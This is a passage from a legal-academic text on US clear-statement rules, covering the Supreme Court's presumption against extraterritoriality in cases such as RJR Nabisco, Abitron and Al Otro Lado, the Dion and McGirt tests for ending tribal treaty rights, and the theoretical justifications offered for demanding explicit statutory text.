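If the provision gives no such indication, the court identifies the provision's focus and asks where the conduct relevant to that focus occurred. If that conduct occurred in the United States, the application is domestic and permissible, even if other conduct occurred abroad. If it occurred abroad, the claim fails, even if other conduct occurred in the United States.

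The case concerned the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970 (RICO), which Congress passed to fight organised crime. Among other things, it forbids running an enterprise through a "pattern of racketeering activity", and it defines that activity by a long list of other crimes, called predicates. A separate section lets "any person injured in his business or property" by a violation sue for three times the loss. The European Community and 26 of its member states accused the tobacco company RJR Nabisco of joining a global scheme to launder drug money. According to their complaint, traffickers sold drugs in Europe, and the proceeds eventually paid for RJR's cigarettes.

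Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, first found the presumption rebutted for RICO's prohibitions. No sentence in RICO extends it to other countries, but several of its predicates expressly cover foreign conduct. One of them, killing an American national who is outside the United States, can only happen abroad. By listing such crimes, Congress had clearly indicated that a pattern of racketeering could include them. RICO's prohibitions therefore apply abroad only to the extent that the particular predicates do. A prosecutor could rely on a foreign killing covered by that predicate, but could not use RICO to apply a purely domestic criminal law abroad. The seven justices who took part agreed on this and agreed that the Europeans' allegations were adequate.

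The justices split four to three on the right to sue. Alito applied the presumption again, separately, to the section on private suits, because a private remedy can cause more friction with other countries than a prohibition alone. Private plaintiffs do not exercise a prosecutor's restraint, and triple damages could let people avoid the more modest remedies available in their own courts. This time he found no clear indication that the section covered foreign injuries. It contains none of the foreign predicates, and the word "any" in "any person injured" was too general. A private plaintiff must therefore prove a domestic injury to business or property. The Europeans had given up their claims for domestic injuries, so they lost.

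Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined on this point by Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, thought the section on suits should reach as far abroad as the prohibitions, because it gives a remedy for violating them and does not distinguish foreign injuries from domestic ones. She also thought it odd to worry about offending foreign governments in a case that foreign governments had brought against an American company. Alito replied that the Court could not adopt a special rule for foreign governments, because other plaintiffs would sue under the same words. This follows the logic of *Clark v. Martinez*, where the same words had to have one meaning for everyone they covered. But it means the Court used the presumption to prevent friction with foreign governments in a case where friction was unlikely.

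The domestic-injury requirement is hard to apply when the loss is only financial, as in *Yegiazaryan v. Smagin* (2023). Vitaly Smagin, who lived in Russia, had won a large arbitration award against Ashot Yegiazaryan, who lived in California, and asked a federal court there to enforce it. The court froze Yegiazaryan's California assets, according to Justia. When Yegiazaryan won a multimillion-dollar award in another dispute, he tried to hide the money to avoid the freeze. Smagin sued under RICO. Yegiazaryan argued that the injury was in Russia because a person suffers a financial loss where he lives.

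Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for six justices, rejected a rule based on residence. She held that a court should examine the nature of the injury, the racketeering that caused it, and the scheme's aims and effects. Smagin's injury was his inability to collect a California judgment, and much of the scheme took place in the United States or targeted that judgment. The injury was therefore domestic, even though he was in Russia.

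Alito dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. BakerHostetler's *Supreme Court Expands Understanding of RICO Domestic Injury Requirement* reports that he considered the majority's guidance vague and unworkable. His criticism is fair, since the new inquiry resembles the weighing of circumstances that Scalia had tried to abolish in *Morrison*. But a rule based on residence would also have been arbitrary, because it would have denied Smagin a remedy available to an American creditor with the same California judgment.

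### Trademarks and the difficulty of finding a focus

A week later, the justices disagreed about the second step itself in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). According to Morrison Foerster's *US Supreme Court Eliminates Extraterritorial Applications* (2023), Hetronic sold radio remote controls for construction equipment in more than 45 countries. Abitron had been a licensed distributor but began making its own products under the Hetronic name. It sold most of them in Europe and some directly to American customers. A jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for Abitron's worldwide use of the name, and the trial judge barred Abitron from using it anywhere. The court of appeals narrowed that order but upheld the damages, reasoning that the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, covered all of Abitron's foreign infringement.

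The Supreme Court unanimously set the judgment aside. At the first step, it found no clear indication that the two provisions applied abroad. The Lanham Act governs marks used in "commerce", which it defines as "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress". In 1952 the Court had relied partly on those words to apply the Act to an American who sold fake Bulova watches in Mexico. Rehnquist defended that result in 1991, contrasting the Act's broad definition with Title VII's boilerplate. In 2023 the Court found the same definition insufficient, although Congress had not weakened it. Rehnquist's opinion could therefore have misled a drafter who copied the Lanham Act's language to make a statute apply abroad.

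At the second step, Alito, writing for five justices, declined to decide what the Act focused on. Hetronic thought it focused on protecting Hetronic's reputation, while others thought it focused on preventing consumers from confusing one maker's goods with another's. Because the Act forbids an infringing "use in commerce", Alito held that this use was the relevant conduct whatever the Act's focus, and that it had to occur in the United States.

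Sotomayor, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Kagan and Amy Coney Barrett, thought the Act's focus was consumer confusion. She would have applied the Act to sales abroad that were likely to confuse consumers in the United States. She still thought the court of appeals had gone too far, because it had allowed damages for sales that confused no US consumers.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Alito's opinion but wrote separately that a seller may use a mark in American commerce without selling anything in the United States. Her example was a German company that puts a misleading brand on handbags and sells them to American students in Germany. If the students only carry the bags after returning to the United States, the company has not used the mark in American commerce. If they resell the bags there, the mark identifies the goods to American buyers, and the company may be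 liable.

The table applies these views to four kinds of sale.

| Sale of a product with the infringing mark | Alito's majority | Sotomayor |
|---|---|---|
| To a customer in the United States | Covered | Covered |
| In Europe, followed by resale in the United States | Covered on Jackson's account of "use"; Alito did not decide | Covered if it is likely to confuse consumers there |
| In Europe, where the product stays, but the mark confuses consumers in the United States | Not covered | Covered |
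| In Europe, with no confusion in the United States | Not covered | Not covered |

The two tests differ most in the third row. Sotomayor's approach fits the purpose of trademark law better, but a plaintiff could often find some American consumer who was likely to be confused by a foreign product. Alito's test avoids that problem and lets a foreign company follow its own country's trademark law at home without having to consider whether Americans might be confused.

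It is less clear that Alito's test follows from the earlier cases. In *Morrison*, the statute forbade deception, but the Court disregarded where the deception occurred because the statute's focus was on the sale of securities. In *RJR Nabisco*, the private remedy depended on where the injury occurred, not where the defendant acted. A sale is also conduct, so *Morrison* can be reconciled with *Abitron*, but *RJR Nabisco*'s domestic-injury rule is harder to explain as a test of conduct. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) suggests that Alito deliberately placed language in *RJR Nabisco* that he could build on later.

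### How clear the indication must be

Stevens complained in *Morrison* that the majority had turned a flexible presumption into a clear-statement rule. Scalia denied this, at least if a "clear-statement rule" meant that Congress must write "this law applies abroad". He added, "Assuredly context can be consulted as well."

The remark shows that the presumption is not a super-strong clear-statement rule, because a court may infer foreign reach from the way a statute fits together. The best example is RICO, which Alito called a rare statute that clearly applied abroad without an express statement to that effect. He found the necessary indication in another part of the Act. But Scalia was in effect rejecting only a requirement that Congress use particular words, and his remark does not turn the presumption into an ordinary rebuttable one. The context that mattered for RICO was statutory text,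 which courts may read as a whole under any clear-statement rule, as Gorsuch did in *Kirtz*.

The Court has been more willing to apply US law abroad in the past. Clopton (2011) discusses *United States v. Bowman* (1922), which seemed to create an exception to the presumption against extraterritoriality for some frauds against the government. Bowman and others had plotted to cheat a government-owned shipping company over fuel in Rio de Janeiro. The Court inferred from the nature of the crime that Congress wanted the law to apply there, since people can defraud the government from anywhere.

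Marshall would have kept two rules. He accepted a strict one for cases in which American law would displace another country's law over its own people, as it would if American labour law applied to foreign crews on foreign ships. For Americans abroad, he wanted a weaker presumption that a court would use only after considering all the evidence, including legislative history. The Court has since applied one demanding rule to both kinds of case. It has also made the wording stricter, moving from a "clear indication" in *Morrison* to a requirement in *RJR Nabisco* that Congress "affirmatively and unmistakably" instruct that a statute applies abroad.

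Whether statutory context will overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality remains unpredictable. Boureslan and the European Community both relied on provisions that made little sense unless Congress expected the statute to operate abroad, but the Court accepted only the European Community's inference. The RICO predicates are stronger evidence because they describe foreign crimes directly, while the exemption in Title VII only implied that the Act reached foreign workplaces. Even so, no Justice in 1991 offered a convincing alternative purpose for the exemption.

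### Recent disputes, from trade secrets to the border

Clear text still settles some cases easily. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a Chinese manufacturer had used stolen trade secrets to make radios that it sold around the world. Federal trade-secrets law expressly applies to conduct abroad if someone commits "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this provision covered private suits as well as prosecutions, and that Hytera's marketing at American trade shows was enough. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, has since held that copyright provisions on termination and renewal apply worldwide, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International Inc.*

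The presumption has done more to restrict the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims for violations of international law. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Narrows Liability Under the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) explains that between 2013 and 2021 the Court used the presumption to limit claims over abuses outside the United States. In the 2021 case, the plaintiffs said traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. They sued two American companies that bought from such farms. The Court held that general corporate decisions made in the United States were not enough to make the claim domestic. It narrowed liability under the statute again in June 2026, in a case against the technology company Cisco.

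The most contested recent use came the same month in *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado* (2026). Starting in 2016, when crossings from Mexico became crowded, American officers stood at the border and let in only as many asylum seekers as they thought the port could process. Federal law lets a noncitizen apply for asylum who is "physically present in the United States" or "arrives in the United States", and requires officers to inspect people who arrive. The Court held 6–3 that a person does not arrive in the United States if an officer stops them just before they cross the border.

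Alito's main argument was that nobody arrives in a place before entering it. Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that this made the second phrase redundant, since everyone who has entered is already physically present. Alito admitted that her argument had some force, but thought Congress had probably added the phrase to match a new procedure for quickly removing people on arrival.

He then wrote that even if text and context were not enough, the presumption "would tip the scale" against the asylum seekers. Judges usually describe a tie-breaker this way, yet he also repeated the earlier cases' requirement of unmistakable intent. He acknowledged using the presumption for a somewhat different purpose. In *RJR Nabisco* the Court had asked whether provisions with fairly settled meanings applied abroad, but here it used the presumption to help choose the meaning.

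His treatment of the second step is open to question. He said that, on the asylum seekers' reading, the law focused on what happened on the Mexican side of the border. But the law imposes duties on American officers, and the officers who refused to inspect people were standing on American soil. If the refusal is the relevant conduct, as *Abitron*'s emphasis on conduct might suggest, the application was domestic.

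Others objected to using the presumption at all. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Al Otro Lado CAC Amicus Brief* (2026), filed before the decision, argued from history that the presumption's main purpose is to keep statutes within the authority of the United States. Opinio Juris' *Wrong in 1993, Still Wrong in 2026* (2026) revived a point from Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent in *Sale v. Haitian Centers Council* (1993), where the Supreme Court let the government return Haitians stopped at sea without considering whether they were refugees. Blackmun thought the presumption lost its force when a statute did not primarily concern domestic matters. Judges can sensibly assume that Congress was thinking about American workplaces when it wrote an employment law, but they have much less reason to assume that Congress was thinking only about events inside the border when it wrote a law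 about people coming from other countries.

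## Dion, McGirt and the ending of tribal treaty rights

Courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has broken a promise the United States made to a Native American tribe. A treaty with a tribe is an agreement between two governments. Typically the tribe gave up land, and the United States promised money, protection or a smaller territory in return. Congress barred new tribal treaties in 1871, but the existing ones kept the force of federal law.

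A later federal statute can override an earlier treaty. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court applied this principle to treaties with tribes, adding only that Congress would presumably use the power when the interests of the country and the tribes demanded it. Since the Court would not stop Congress from abrogating (ending) a treaty right, a tribe's main protection became the rule that Congress must do so clearly.

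### Three canons that often appear together

Suppose a treaty promises a tribe "the use of the river", and Congress later forbids "any person" to net salmon except with "traditional gear". Three canons could affect a tribal fisherman's case.

Courts read treaties as the tribes understood them, because American officials usually drafted them in English and had the stronger bargaining position. The word "use" in a treaty would therefore include fishing if the tribe lived by it. Courts also resolve ambiguities in statutes about tribes in the tribes' favour, so "traditional gear" in such a statute might include a nylon net of traditional design. They require clear evidence before they hold that Congress has ended a treaty right. The words "any person" are unlikely to meet that requirement by themselves, even though they literally cover a tribal fisherman.

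The first two canons help a court choose among possible meanings. The requirement that Congress be clear when it ends a treaty right is stronger, because it can lead a court to reject the most natural reading of a general ban.

### The eagles and the permit clause

Dwight Dion, a member of the Yankton Sioux Tribe, shot four bald eagles on the tribe's reservation in South Dakota, and a jury convicted him under the Endangered Species Act. Prosecutors had also charged him with shooting a golden eagle in violation of the Eagle Protection Act, but the trial court dismissed that charge. In an 1858 treaty, the Yankton had given up all but 400,000 acres of their land. The treaty placed no limits on hunting on the land they kept, and both sides in the case agreed that it reserved the tribe's exclusive right to hunt there.

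Lower courts disagreed about whether Congress had taken this right away. In *United States v. Jackie White* (1974), the Eighth Circuit refused to find that the Eagle Protection Act had ended Indian hunting rights, because the Act did not explicitly say so. In *United States v. Dean R. Fryberg*, another appeals court agreed with the dissenting judge in *White* and upheld a conviction. The Eighth Circuit then held that Dion had a treaty right to hunt eagles for noncommercial purposes.

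In *United States v. Dion* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Thurgood Marshall acknowledged that the Court had used different standards. Some decisions had required Congress to declare expressly that it was ending a treaty right, while others had also considered legislative history and surrounding circumstances. Marshall preferred an explicit statement because it makes legislators accountable for breaking the treaty, but he did not require one. The essential requirement was "clear evidence that Congress actually considered the conflict" between its plans and the treaty right, and chose to resolve it by abrogating the treaty.

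The Supreme Court found much of that evidence in the structure of the Eagle Protection Act. The Act bans the taking of bald and golden eagles but lets the Secretary of the Interior issue permits "for the religious purposes of Indian tribes". Marshall thought this clause was hard to explain unless Congress understood that the ban otherwise applied to Indians. Congress could have exempted them but instead put their hunting under the Secretary's control.

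The legislative history supported the same conclusion. The original Act of 1940 covered only bald eagles and did not mention Indians. In 1962 Congress considered adding golden eagles, and the first draft only inserted the words "or any golden eagle". The Interior Department then wrote to the committee that many tribes used the birds in religious ceremonies, and drafted the permit clause. The House committee's report listed the demand for ceremonial feathers among the threats to the golden eagle.

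Dion replied that the permits might have been for non-Indians who hunted eagles on the tribes' behalf. Marshall found this implausible because it depended on Indians being unable to meet their own needs even though they were free to hunt on their reservations. The department's first regulations also offered permits only to individual Indians who practised the religion. Dion's better evidence was an internal department memorandum from April 1962, which stated that the Act did not apply on reservations, but Marshall saw no reason to think Congress knew about it.

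The Endangered Species Act barely addressed Indian hunting, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether that Act alone would have ended the treaty right. The Eagle Protection Act had already removed the right to take bald eagles, so Dion could not use that right as a defence.

According to *After United States v Dion*, an article on the decision, the Court reviewed and clarified its earlier standards. The resulting test is unusual among clear-statement rules because it accepts evidence from outside the statutory text, which *Atascadero* had excluded a year earlier. In that respect, it resembles a rebuttable presumption. But the evidence must show that Congress noticed the conflict with the treaty right and decided to end that right. A broad ban can therefore fail the test, while a narrow permit clause can pass it when read with a committee report.

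Marshall may have applied the test less strictly than he stated it. The 1962 documents he quoted discuss Indian religion and the demand for feathers, but none mentions a treaty. They are strong evidence that Congress meant to restrict Indian hunting, but weaker evidence that it considered what the United States had promised the Yankton. Awkwardly for tribes, the accommodation Congress made for their religion became the main evidence that it had ended their hunting right. In his *Arabian American Oil* dissent, Marshall later drew the same kind of inference from Title VII's exemption.

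### Rights that survived silence

In *Menominee Tribe of Indians v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to infer abrogation from a statute that seemed to put a tribe under ordinary state law. An 1854 treaty gave the Menominee a reservation in Wisconsin "to be held as Indian lands are held". Although the treaty did not mention hunting or fishing, Justice William O. Douglas read this phrase to include the right to do both. The parties had chosen the land because it had plenty of game, and the tribe would hardly have accepted it without a right to hunt.

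In 1954 Congress passed a law to end federal supervision of the Menominee tribe and apply state laws to its members as they applied to other citizens. Wisconsin concluded that its hunting and fishing rules now covered the tribe, and the state's highest court agreed. The tribe then sued the United States for compensation. In the Supreme Court, both the tribe and the federal government argued that the tribe's treaty hunting and fishing rights had survived. If so, the tribe would keep them and the government would owe nothing.

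Six justices agreed. Douglas declined to read the law as a "backhanded way" of ending the rights. Two months after passing it, Congress had amended another statute that gave Wisconsin authority over crimes in Indian country but preserved treaty rights to hunt and fish. Douglas read the two laws together. He also quoted the senator who had guided the 1954 law through Congress, who said it violated no treaty obligation. He doubted that Congress would silently expose the United States to a claim for compensation while trying to settle its financial obligations to the tribe.

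Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented, emphasising the words that put the Menominee under state law. Other evidence also supported them, since the tribe's lawyer had warned Congress that silence would abolish the hunting rights, and Congress had before it a rival bill that expressly preserved them. Under the later *Dion* test, the warning and the bill would be good evidence that legislators knew about the conflict, but would not show that they chose to resolve it against the tribe, especially after the sponsor had denied doing so.

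*Minnesota v. Mille Lacs Band of Chippewa Indians* (1999) shows how the canons work at different stages of one case. In an 1837 treaty, several Chippewa bands sold land but kept the privilege of hunting, fishing and gathering wild rice there "during the pleasure of the President", according to the opinion on FindLaw. Minnesota made three arguments that the privilege had ended, and the Court rejected each by five votes to four.

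The state first pointed to an 1850 order by President Zachary Taylor that revoked the privilege and told the Chippewa to leave. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor held that Taylor had no authority to order their removal and that the revocation was part of the same invalid policy. A president could still revoke the privilege in the way the treaty allowed.

The next argument concerned an 1855 treaty in which the Mille Lacs Band gave up "any and all right, title, and interest, of whatsoever nature" in other lands. These words could easily include hunting rights, but O'Connor read them as the Chippewa would have understood them. According to the record, the negotiations were about buying land, and nobody mentioned hunting. One chief summed up the government's aim as "You want land." A few months later, the same American negotiator made a treaty with another group of Chippewa that expressly surrendered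 fishing rights, so he knew how to write such a clause. Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought the Court should have given the sweeping words their ordinary effect.

Only Minnesota's last argument raised the *Dion* test directly. The state argued that the privilege ended in 1858, when Congress admitted it to the Union "on an equal footing with the original States". O'Connor found nothing in the statute to suggest that Congress had considered Chippewa rights, and Minnesota offered no legislative history suggesting it had. *Ward v. Race Horse* (1896) had treated a tribe's hunting right as incompatible with Wyoming's equality with older states. O'Connor answered that a state can control its wildlife even if federal treaties limit that control. The Court expressly repudiated *Race Horse* in *Herrera v. Wyoming* (2019).

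### McGirt and the Creek reservation

The Court adopted a more text-centred approach in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of serious sexual offences against a small child. Federal law gives the federal government exclusive authority over certain major crimes by Indians in "Indian country", which includes land within a reservation. McGirt committed his crimes on land that nineteenth-century treaties had set aside for the Creek Nation. Oklahoma therefore had no authority to try him if the Creek reservation still existed.

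The Creek had accepted this land after the United States forced them out of Georgia and Alabama. In treaties of 1832 and 1833, the United States promised them a permanent home. In 1866 it reduced the area by treaty but promised to set the remainder apart forever. Around 1900, Congress pressed the tribe to divide its communal land into private plots, a policy called allotment. Many owners later sold their plots to non-Indians. Congress also abolished the tribe's courts and restricted its government before Oklahoma became a state in 1907.

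Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for five justices, agreed that Congress had broken many promises to the Creek, but found no law ending the reservation. The Court did not require any particular words, but it looked for language such as a "present and total surrender of all tribal interests". Congress had used explicit language elsewhere, as when it abolished the reservation lines of the Ponca and Otoe tribes in 1904, but the Creek allotment agreement contained nothing comparable.

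Gorsuch treated allotment as a change in who owned the land, which need not change who governed it. Homesteaders across the American West also received land from the federal government, and the United States kept its sovereignty over that land. The allotment agreement provided that the Creek government would "not continue" past 1906, subject to further legislation, but in 1906 Congress passed a law that continued it.

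Chief Justice John Roberts, joined in nearly all of his dissent by three other justices, thought the majority had ignored the Supreme Court's established method. Since *Solem v. Bartlett* (1984), the Court had examined three kinds of evidence:

- the statutes themselves
- what people understood when Congress passed them, including the history of the negotiations
- how officials treated the area afterwards, and who settled there

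Roberts argued that the statutes had to be read together against this background. Congress had given Indians and non-Indians one legal system, dismantled the Creek government, ended the tribe's title to its land and made its members citizens of a new state. He thought it made little sense to look for a "cession" to the United States, because Congress was transferring the land to individual Creeks and town residents. The deeds conveyed "all right, title, and interest of the Creek Nation".

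Roberts also relied on a century of practice. Oklahoma had prosecuted serious crimes in the area without challenge, and the Court's reasoning threatened the state's authority over Indians throughout its eastern half, where 1.8 million people lived. Gorsuch answered that Oklahoma's practice was a poor guide to federal law. For decades the state had also prosecuted Indians for major crimes on certain individually owned Indian plots, until its own courts admitted in 1989 that it had no authority to do so. Later practice might help explain an ambiguous phrase, but Gorsuch would not use it to create an ambiguity.

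Roberts described the Court's earlier method more accurately than Gorsuch did. *Solem* had expressly allowed courts to find that a reservation had shrunk, even if the statute's text suggested otherwise, when other evidence unequivocally showed a widespread understanding that it would shrink. Gorsuch could reply that the Court had never found a reservation ended without first concluding that a statute required it.

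Roberts argued that legislators around 1900 often failed to specify what happened to reservations because they expected all of them to disappear within a generation. Even if that explains the unclear text, it doesn't prove that Congress decided to end the Creek reservation. Congress might have left the reservation in place because it thought no further law was necessary. Under *Dion*, Congress must choose to end a treaty right, and expecting the right to disappear is not enough.

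*McGirt* did not overrule *Dion*, and the two cases involved slightly different questions, since *Dion* concerned a hunting right and *McGirt* the boundaries of a reservation. Their approaches to evidence are still hard to reconcile. Marshall allowed reliable legislative history to help establish abrogation in *Dion*, whereas Gorsuch in *McGirt* would use outside sources only to clarify ambiguous text. Dion might well have lost under either approach, because the permit clause was in the statute.

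### When the canons give way

A tribe can lose the benefit of an ambiguity if another canon supports the opposite reading. In *Chickasaw Nation v. United States* (2001), two tribes sought the exemption from federal gambling taxes that states have. The law on tribal gambling applied certain tax provisions to tribes in the same way as to states. A parenthesis listed the chapter that imposed the gambling taxes, but the surrounding sentence concerned only reporting and withholding tax on winnings. The Court ruled against the tribes by seven votes to two, treating the reference to the chapter as a drafting mistake. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the pro-tribal canon was not mandatory and that a canon against implied tax exemptions offset it. The case did not involve the ending of a treaty right, so it provides little evidence about the strength of the *Dion* test.

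The outcome of *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) depended on which presumption the Court started from. Victor Manuel Castro-Huerta, who was not an Indian, had neglected his Cherokee stepdaughter in Tulsa. The Court held, five to four, that the state could prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians in Indian country, alongside the federal government. Justice Brett Kavanaugh presumed that a state has authority throughout its territory unless federal law takes it away, and he found no ambiguity in the relevant statute for the pro-tribal canon to resolve. Gorsuch, in dissent, presumed that tribes are free from state power and looked for a law that clearly gave Oklahoma this authority. When a statute is silent, the choice between these presumptions largely decides the case, and a canon for resolving ambiguity provides no basis for choosing.

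The clear-statement rule for ending treaty rights also does not help a tribe establish that a right exists. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), everyone accepted that the Navajo reservation, established by an 1868 treaty, carried a right to use water. The Navajo argued that the treaty also required the United States to assess their water needs and plan how to meet them. Kavanaugh, again writing for a majority of five, held that the treaty imposed no such duty because its text did not mention one. Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the Navajo wanted something more modest, mainly an account of the water rights the government held for them. He read the treaty in light of what the Navajo had understood when they agreed to it.

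Disputes over *McGirt* have continued in Oklahoma's courts. In *City of Tulsa v. O'Brien* (2024), the state's highest criminal court used the reasoning of *Castro-Huerta* to let Tulsa prosecute a member of the Osage Nation for driving offences on the Creek reservation. In *Stroble v. Oklahoma Tax Commission* (2025), the Oklahoma Supreme Court declined to extend *McGirt* to taxation, so a Creek citizen who lived and worked on the reservation still owed state income tax. Gorsuch had left room for the tax dispute in his *McGirt* opinion, which decided only what counts as Indian country under a federal criminal statute, though he acknowledged that many civil laws borrow the same definition.

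## Reasons for demanding explicit text

The Supreme Court has demanded clear evidence that Congress meant to override interests as different as a promise to a tribe and a state's choice of judges. Its reasons for such demands vary. Sometimes it says that Congress probably did not intend the disputed effect, that people need fair notice of it, that Congress should deliberate before imposing it, or that it threatens a constitutional value that courts rarely enforce directly.

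These reasons support canons of different strength. If courts use a canon only to estimate what Congress wanted, good evidence of that should defeat it, but a court can apply a canon that protects a constitutional value even while it suspects that Congress wanted the opposite.

### Which reason fits which canon

Likely intent best justifies demanding explicit text when a statute might apply to conduct abroad, since legislators usually have domestic problems in mind. It also explains much of *Bond*, since Congress was probably not thinking of a minor chemical burn on someone's thumb when it implemented a chemical weapons treaty.

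The argument from likely congressional intent is weaker for the canons that protect states. In *When Canons Can Corrupt*, McGarity (2025) finds no empirical basis for assuming that Congress is reluctant to intrude on state affairs. He argues that Congress passed environmental laws in fields the states had once controlled because the states were not protecting people adequately. Likely intent is also a poor defence of constitutional avoidance. *Chevron and the Substantive Canons* (2010), a Harvard Law Review note, quotes the law professor John Manning's remark that "virtually no one (except the Supreme Court Justices)" still finds that defence plausible.

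Accurately estimating what Congress probably intended does not easily justify ignoring other evidence of its intent. In *Arlington*, for example, the Court refused to rely on a committee's statement that parents could recover experts' fees. Congress's likely intent supports a rebuttable presumption, but it supports a clear-statement rule only if legislative history misleads judges more often than it helps them.

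Fair notice matters most to those who must act before they know how a court will read the law, such as a state deciding whether to accept a grant or a defendant deciding whether to plead guilty. *Muddy Waters*, an article on special-education grants, ties the rule on spending conditions to notice of a state's essential obligations, much as Breyer did in *Arlington*. But notice does little to explain why waivers of sovereign immunity must be explicit. The federal agency in *Kirtz* already had a duty to correct its credit reports, and it could have obeyed without being warned that consumers might sue.

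A more general reason for demanding explicit text is that it helps ensure Congress has deliberated. O'Connor relied on this reason in *Gregory* and Stevens in *Landgraf*, and the *Dion* test comes close to restating it, since courts must decide whether Congress considered the conflict with a treaty. It is also the best defence of the immunity rules, because lawsuits can commit public money. However, explicit text is an imperfect sign of deliberation, because Congress can pass a clear sentence buried in a long bill without debating it, or debate an issue at length and still settle on vague wording.

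The remaining reason is to protect underenforced norms, constitutional values that judges accept but cannot easily turn into limits on Congress, often because they cannot draw a workable line. *Gregory* is the model case, because *Garcia* had abandoned the attempt to define which state functions were protected from Congress. This reason explains the avoidance canon poorly, since courts regularly enforce due process and free speech by striking down laws. It also only partly explains the canons on state immunity and spending conditions, where the Court now enforces some limits directly, as *Landor* shows.

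The table gives a rough rating of how well each reason supports each canon.

| Canon | Likely intent | Notice and reliance | Deliberation | Underenforced constitutional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State self-government (*Gregory*) | Partial | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Local crime (*Bond*) | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Government immunity (*Nordic Village*) | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial |
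| Conditions on federal money (*Pennhurst*) | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Constitutional avoidance (*Zadvydas*) | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Retroactivity (*Landgraf*) | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Conduct abroad (*Morrison*) | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Tribal treaty rights (*Dion*) | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |

The canons on retroactivity and tribal treaty rights have the strongest overall case, because none of the four reasons is weak for either. The avoidance canon has the weakest, although it has its own justification, which is to spare courts unnecessary constitutional rulings.

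### Resistance norms and the price of clear text

In *Constitutional Avoidance, Resistance Norms, and the Preservation of Judicial Review* (2000), the law professor Ernest Young offered a theory of how a constitutional value can affect legislation without limiting what Congress may do. He defined resistance norms as "constitutional rules that raise obstacles to particular governmental actions without barring those actions entirely".

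Suppose a senator wants the age discrimination law to cover appointed state judges. *Gregory* allows this only if the bill identifies judges in terms nobody could mistake, so the senator cannot rely on a court to read a broad definition generously. Governors and state chief justices can then see what the bill would do and lobby against it. The senator may lose votes that a vaguer bill would have kept, and may have to make concessions to win them back. If the bill passes with that language, courts will apply it, and Missouri will no longer be able to enforce its retirement rule against those judges.

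Clear-statement rules protect the states by making laws that affect them politically harder to enact. Manning calls this added difficulty a "clarity tax". Stephenson (2008), in *The Price of Public Action*, analyses such rules as a way for courts to increase the effort needed to enact a law. A judge may be unable to tell whether a law is valuable enough to justify its effect on the states, but its supporters' willingness to make the extra effort is some evidence that it is. The evidence is imperfect because a well-organised industry can make that effort more easily than scattered patients or prisoners can.

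This theory also answers Posner's complaint that avoidance creates a judge-made penumbra around the Constitution. Young accepted that the canon has constitutional force and argued that a judge who uses it "is enforcing the Constitution itself". A defender of the canon must therefore show that the value it protects comes from the Constitution.

The case for demanding explicit text also depends on whether the protected party can already resist legislation. Kovvali, in *Constitutional Avoidance and Presidential Power*, argues that the canon makes little sense as a protection for the president, whose veto already forces Congress to be unusually united. States and tribes have no veto, so a clear-statement requirement does more for them. But some people who favour strong limits on federal power doubt that it does enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Clear Statement Rules and Federalism*, a post about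 a ruling that excused school districts from part of a federal education law, denies that clear-statement rules are a valuable alternative to such limits.

Cass Sunstein's *Nondelegation Canons* (2000) focuses more on who makes the decision. Sunstein, a law professor, wanted certain choices to be made through legislative deliberation and bargaining, not by an executive agency interpreting a vague statute. In *Bowen*, for example, a federal department had tried to recover past payments from hospitals without clear authority from Congress. According to *Chevron and the Substantive Canons*, Sunstein also thought that specific canons were easier to administer than a general limit on delegation. A judge can more easily decide whether Congress authorised retroactive rules than whether it gave an agency too much power overall.

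But Congress can deliberate only about problems it foresees. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, halted evictions in areas with many infections. Its statute let it make rules that it judged necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court demanded "exceedingly clear language" and held that the statute was not clear enough to authorise the moratorium. McGarity objects that, to write such explicit text, Congress would have had to anticipate that tenants would need to stay at home during an epidemic. The case shows a drawback of Sunstein's approach, though he could reply that Congress could have authorised the moratorium once the pandemic began.

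In *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002), Einer Elhauge argued that courts should ordinarily follow their best estimate of what the legislature wants. When they cannot estimate this reliably, they should sometimes choose the reading more likely to provoke a legislative response. That often means ruling against the politically stronger side, which is better able to persuade Congress to correct the court. Lenity fits this account well, because prosecutors can go to Congress more easily than criminal defendants can. The canons favouring tribes also fit.

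Elhauge's logic seems to count against several of the other rules. If a court wrongly lets a plaintiff sue the United States, the Justice Department can ask Congress to restore immunity. If the court wrongly dismisses the suit, someone like Stanmore Cooper, the pilot whose medical records the government disclosed, has to interest Congress in changing the Privacy Act. States also have far more influence in Congress than the residents of Pennhurst had. A court trying to prompt Congress to correct it would therefore often rule against the government, whereas the immunity and spending rules favour the government.

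### Whether the Constitution contains such values

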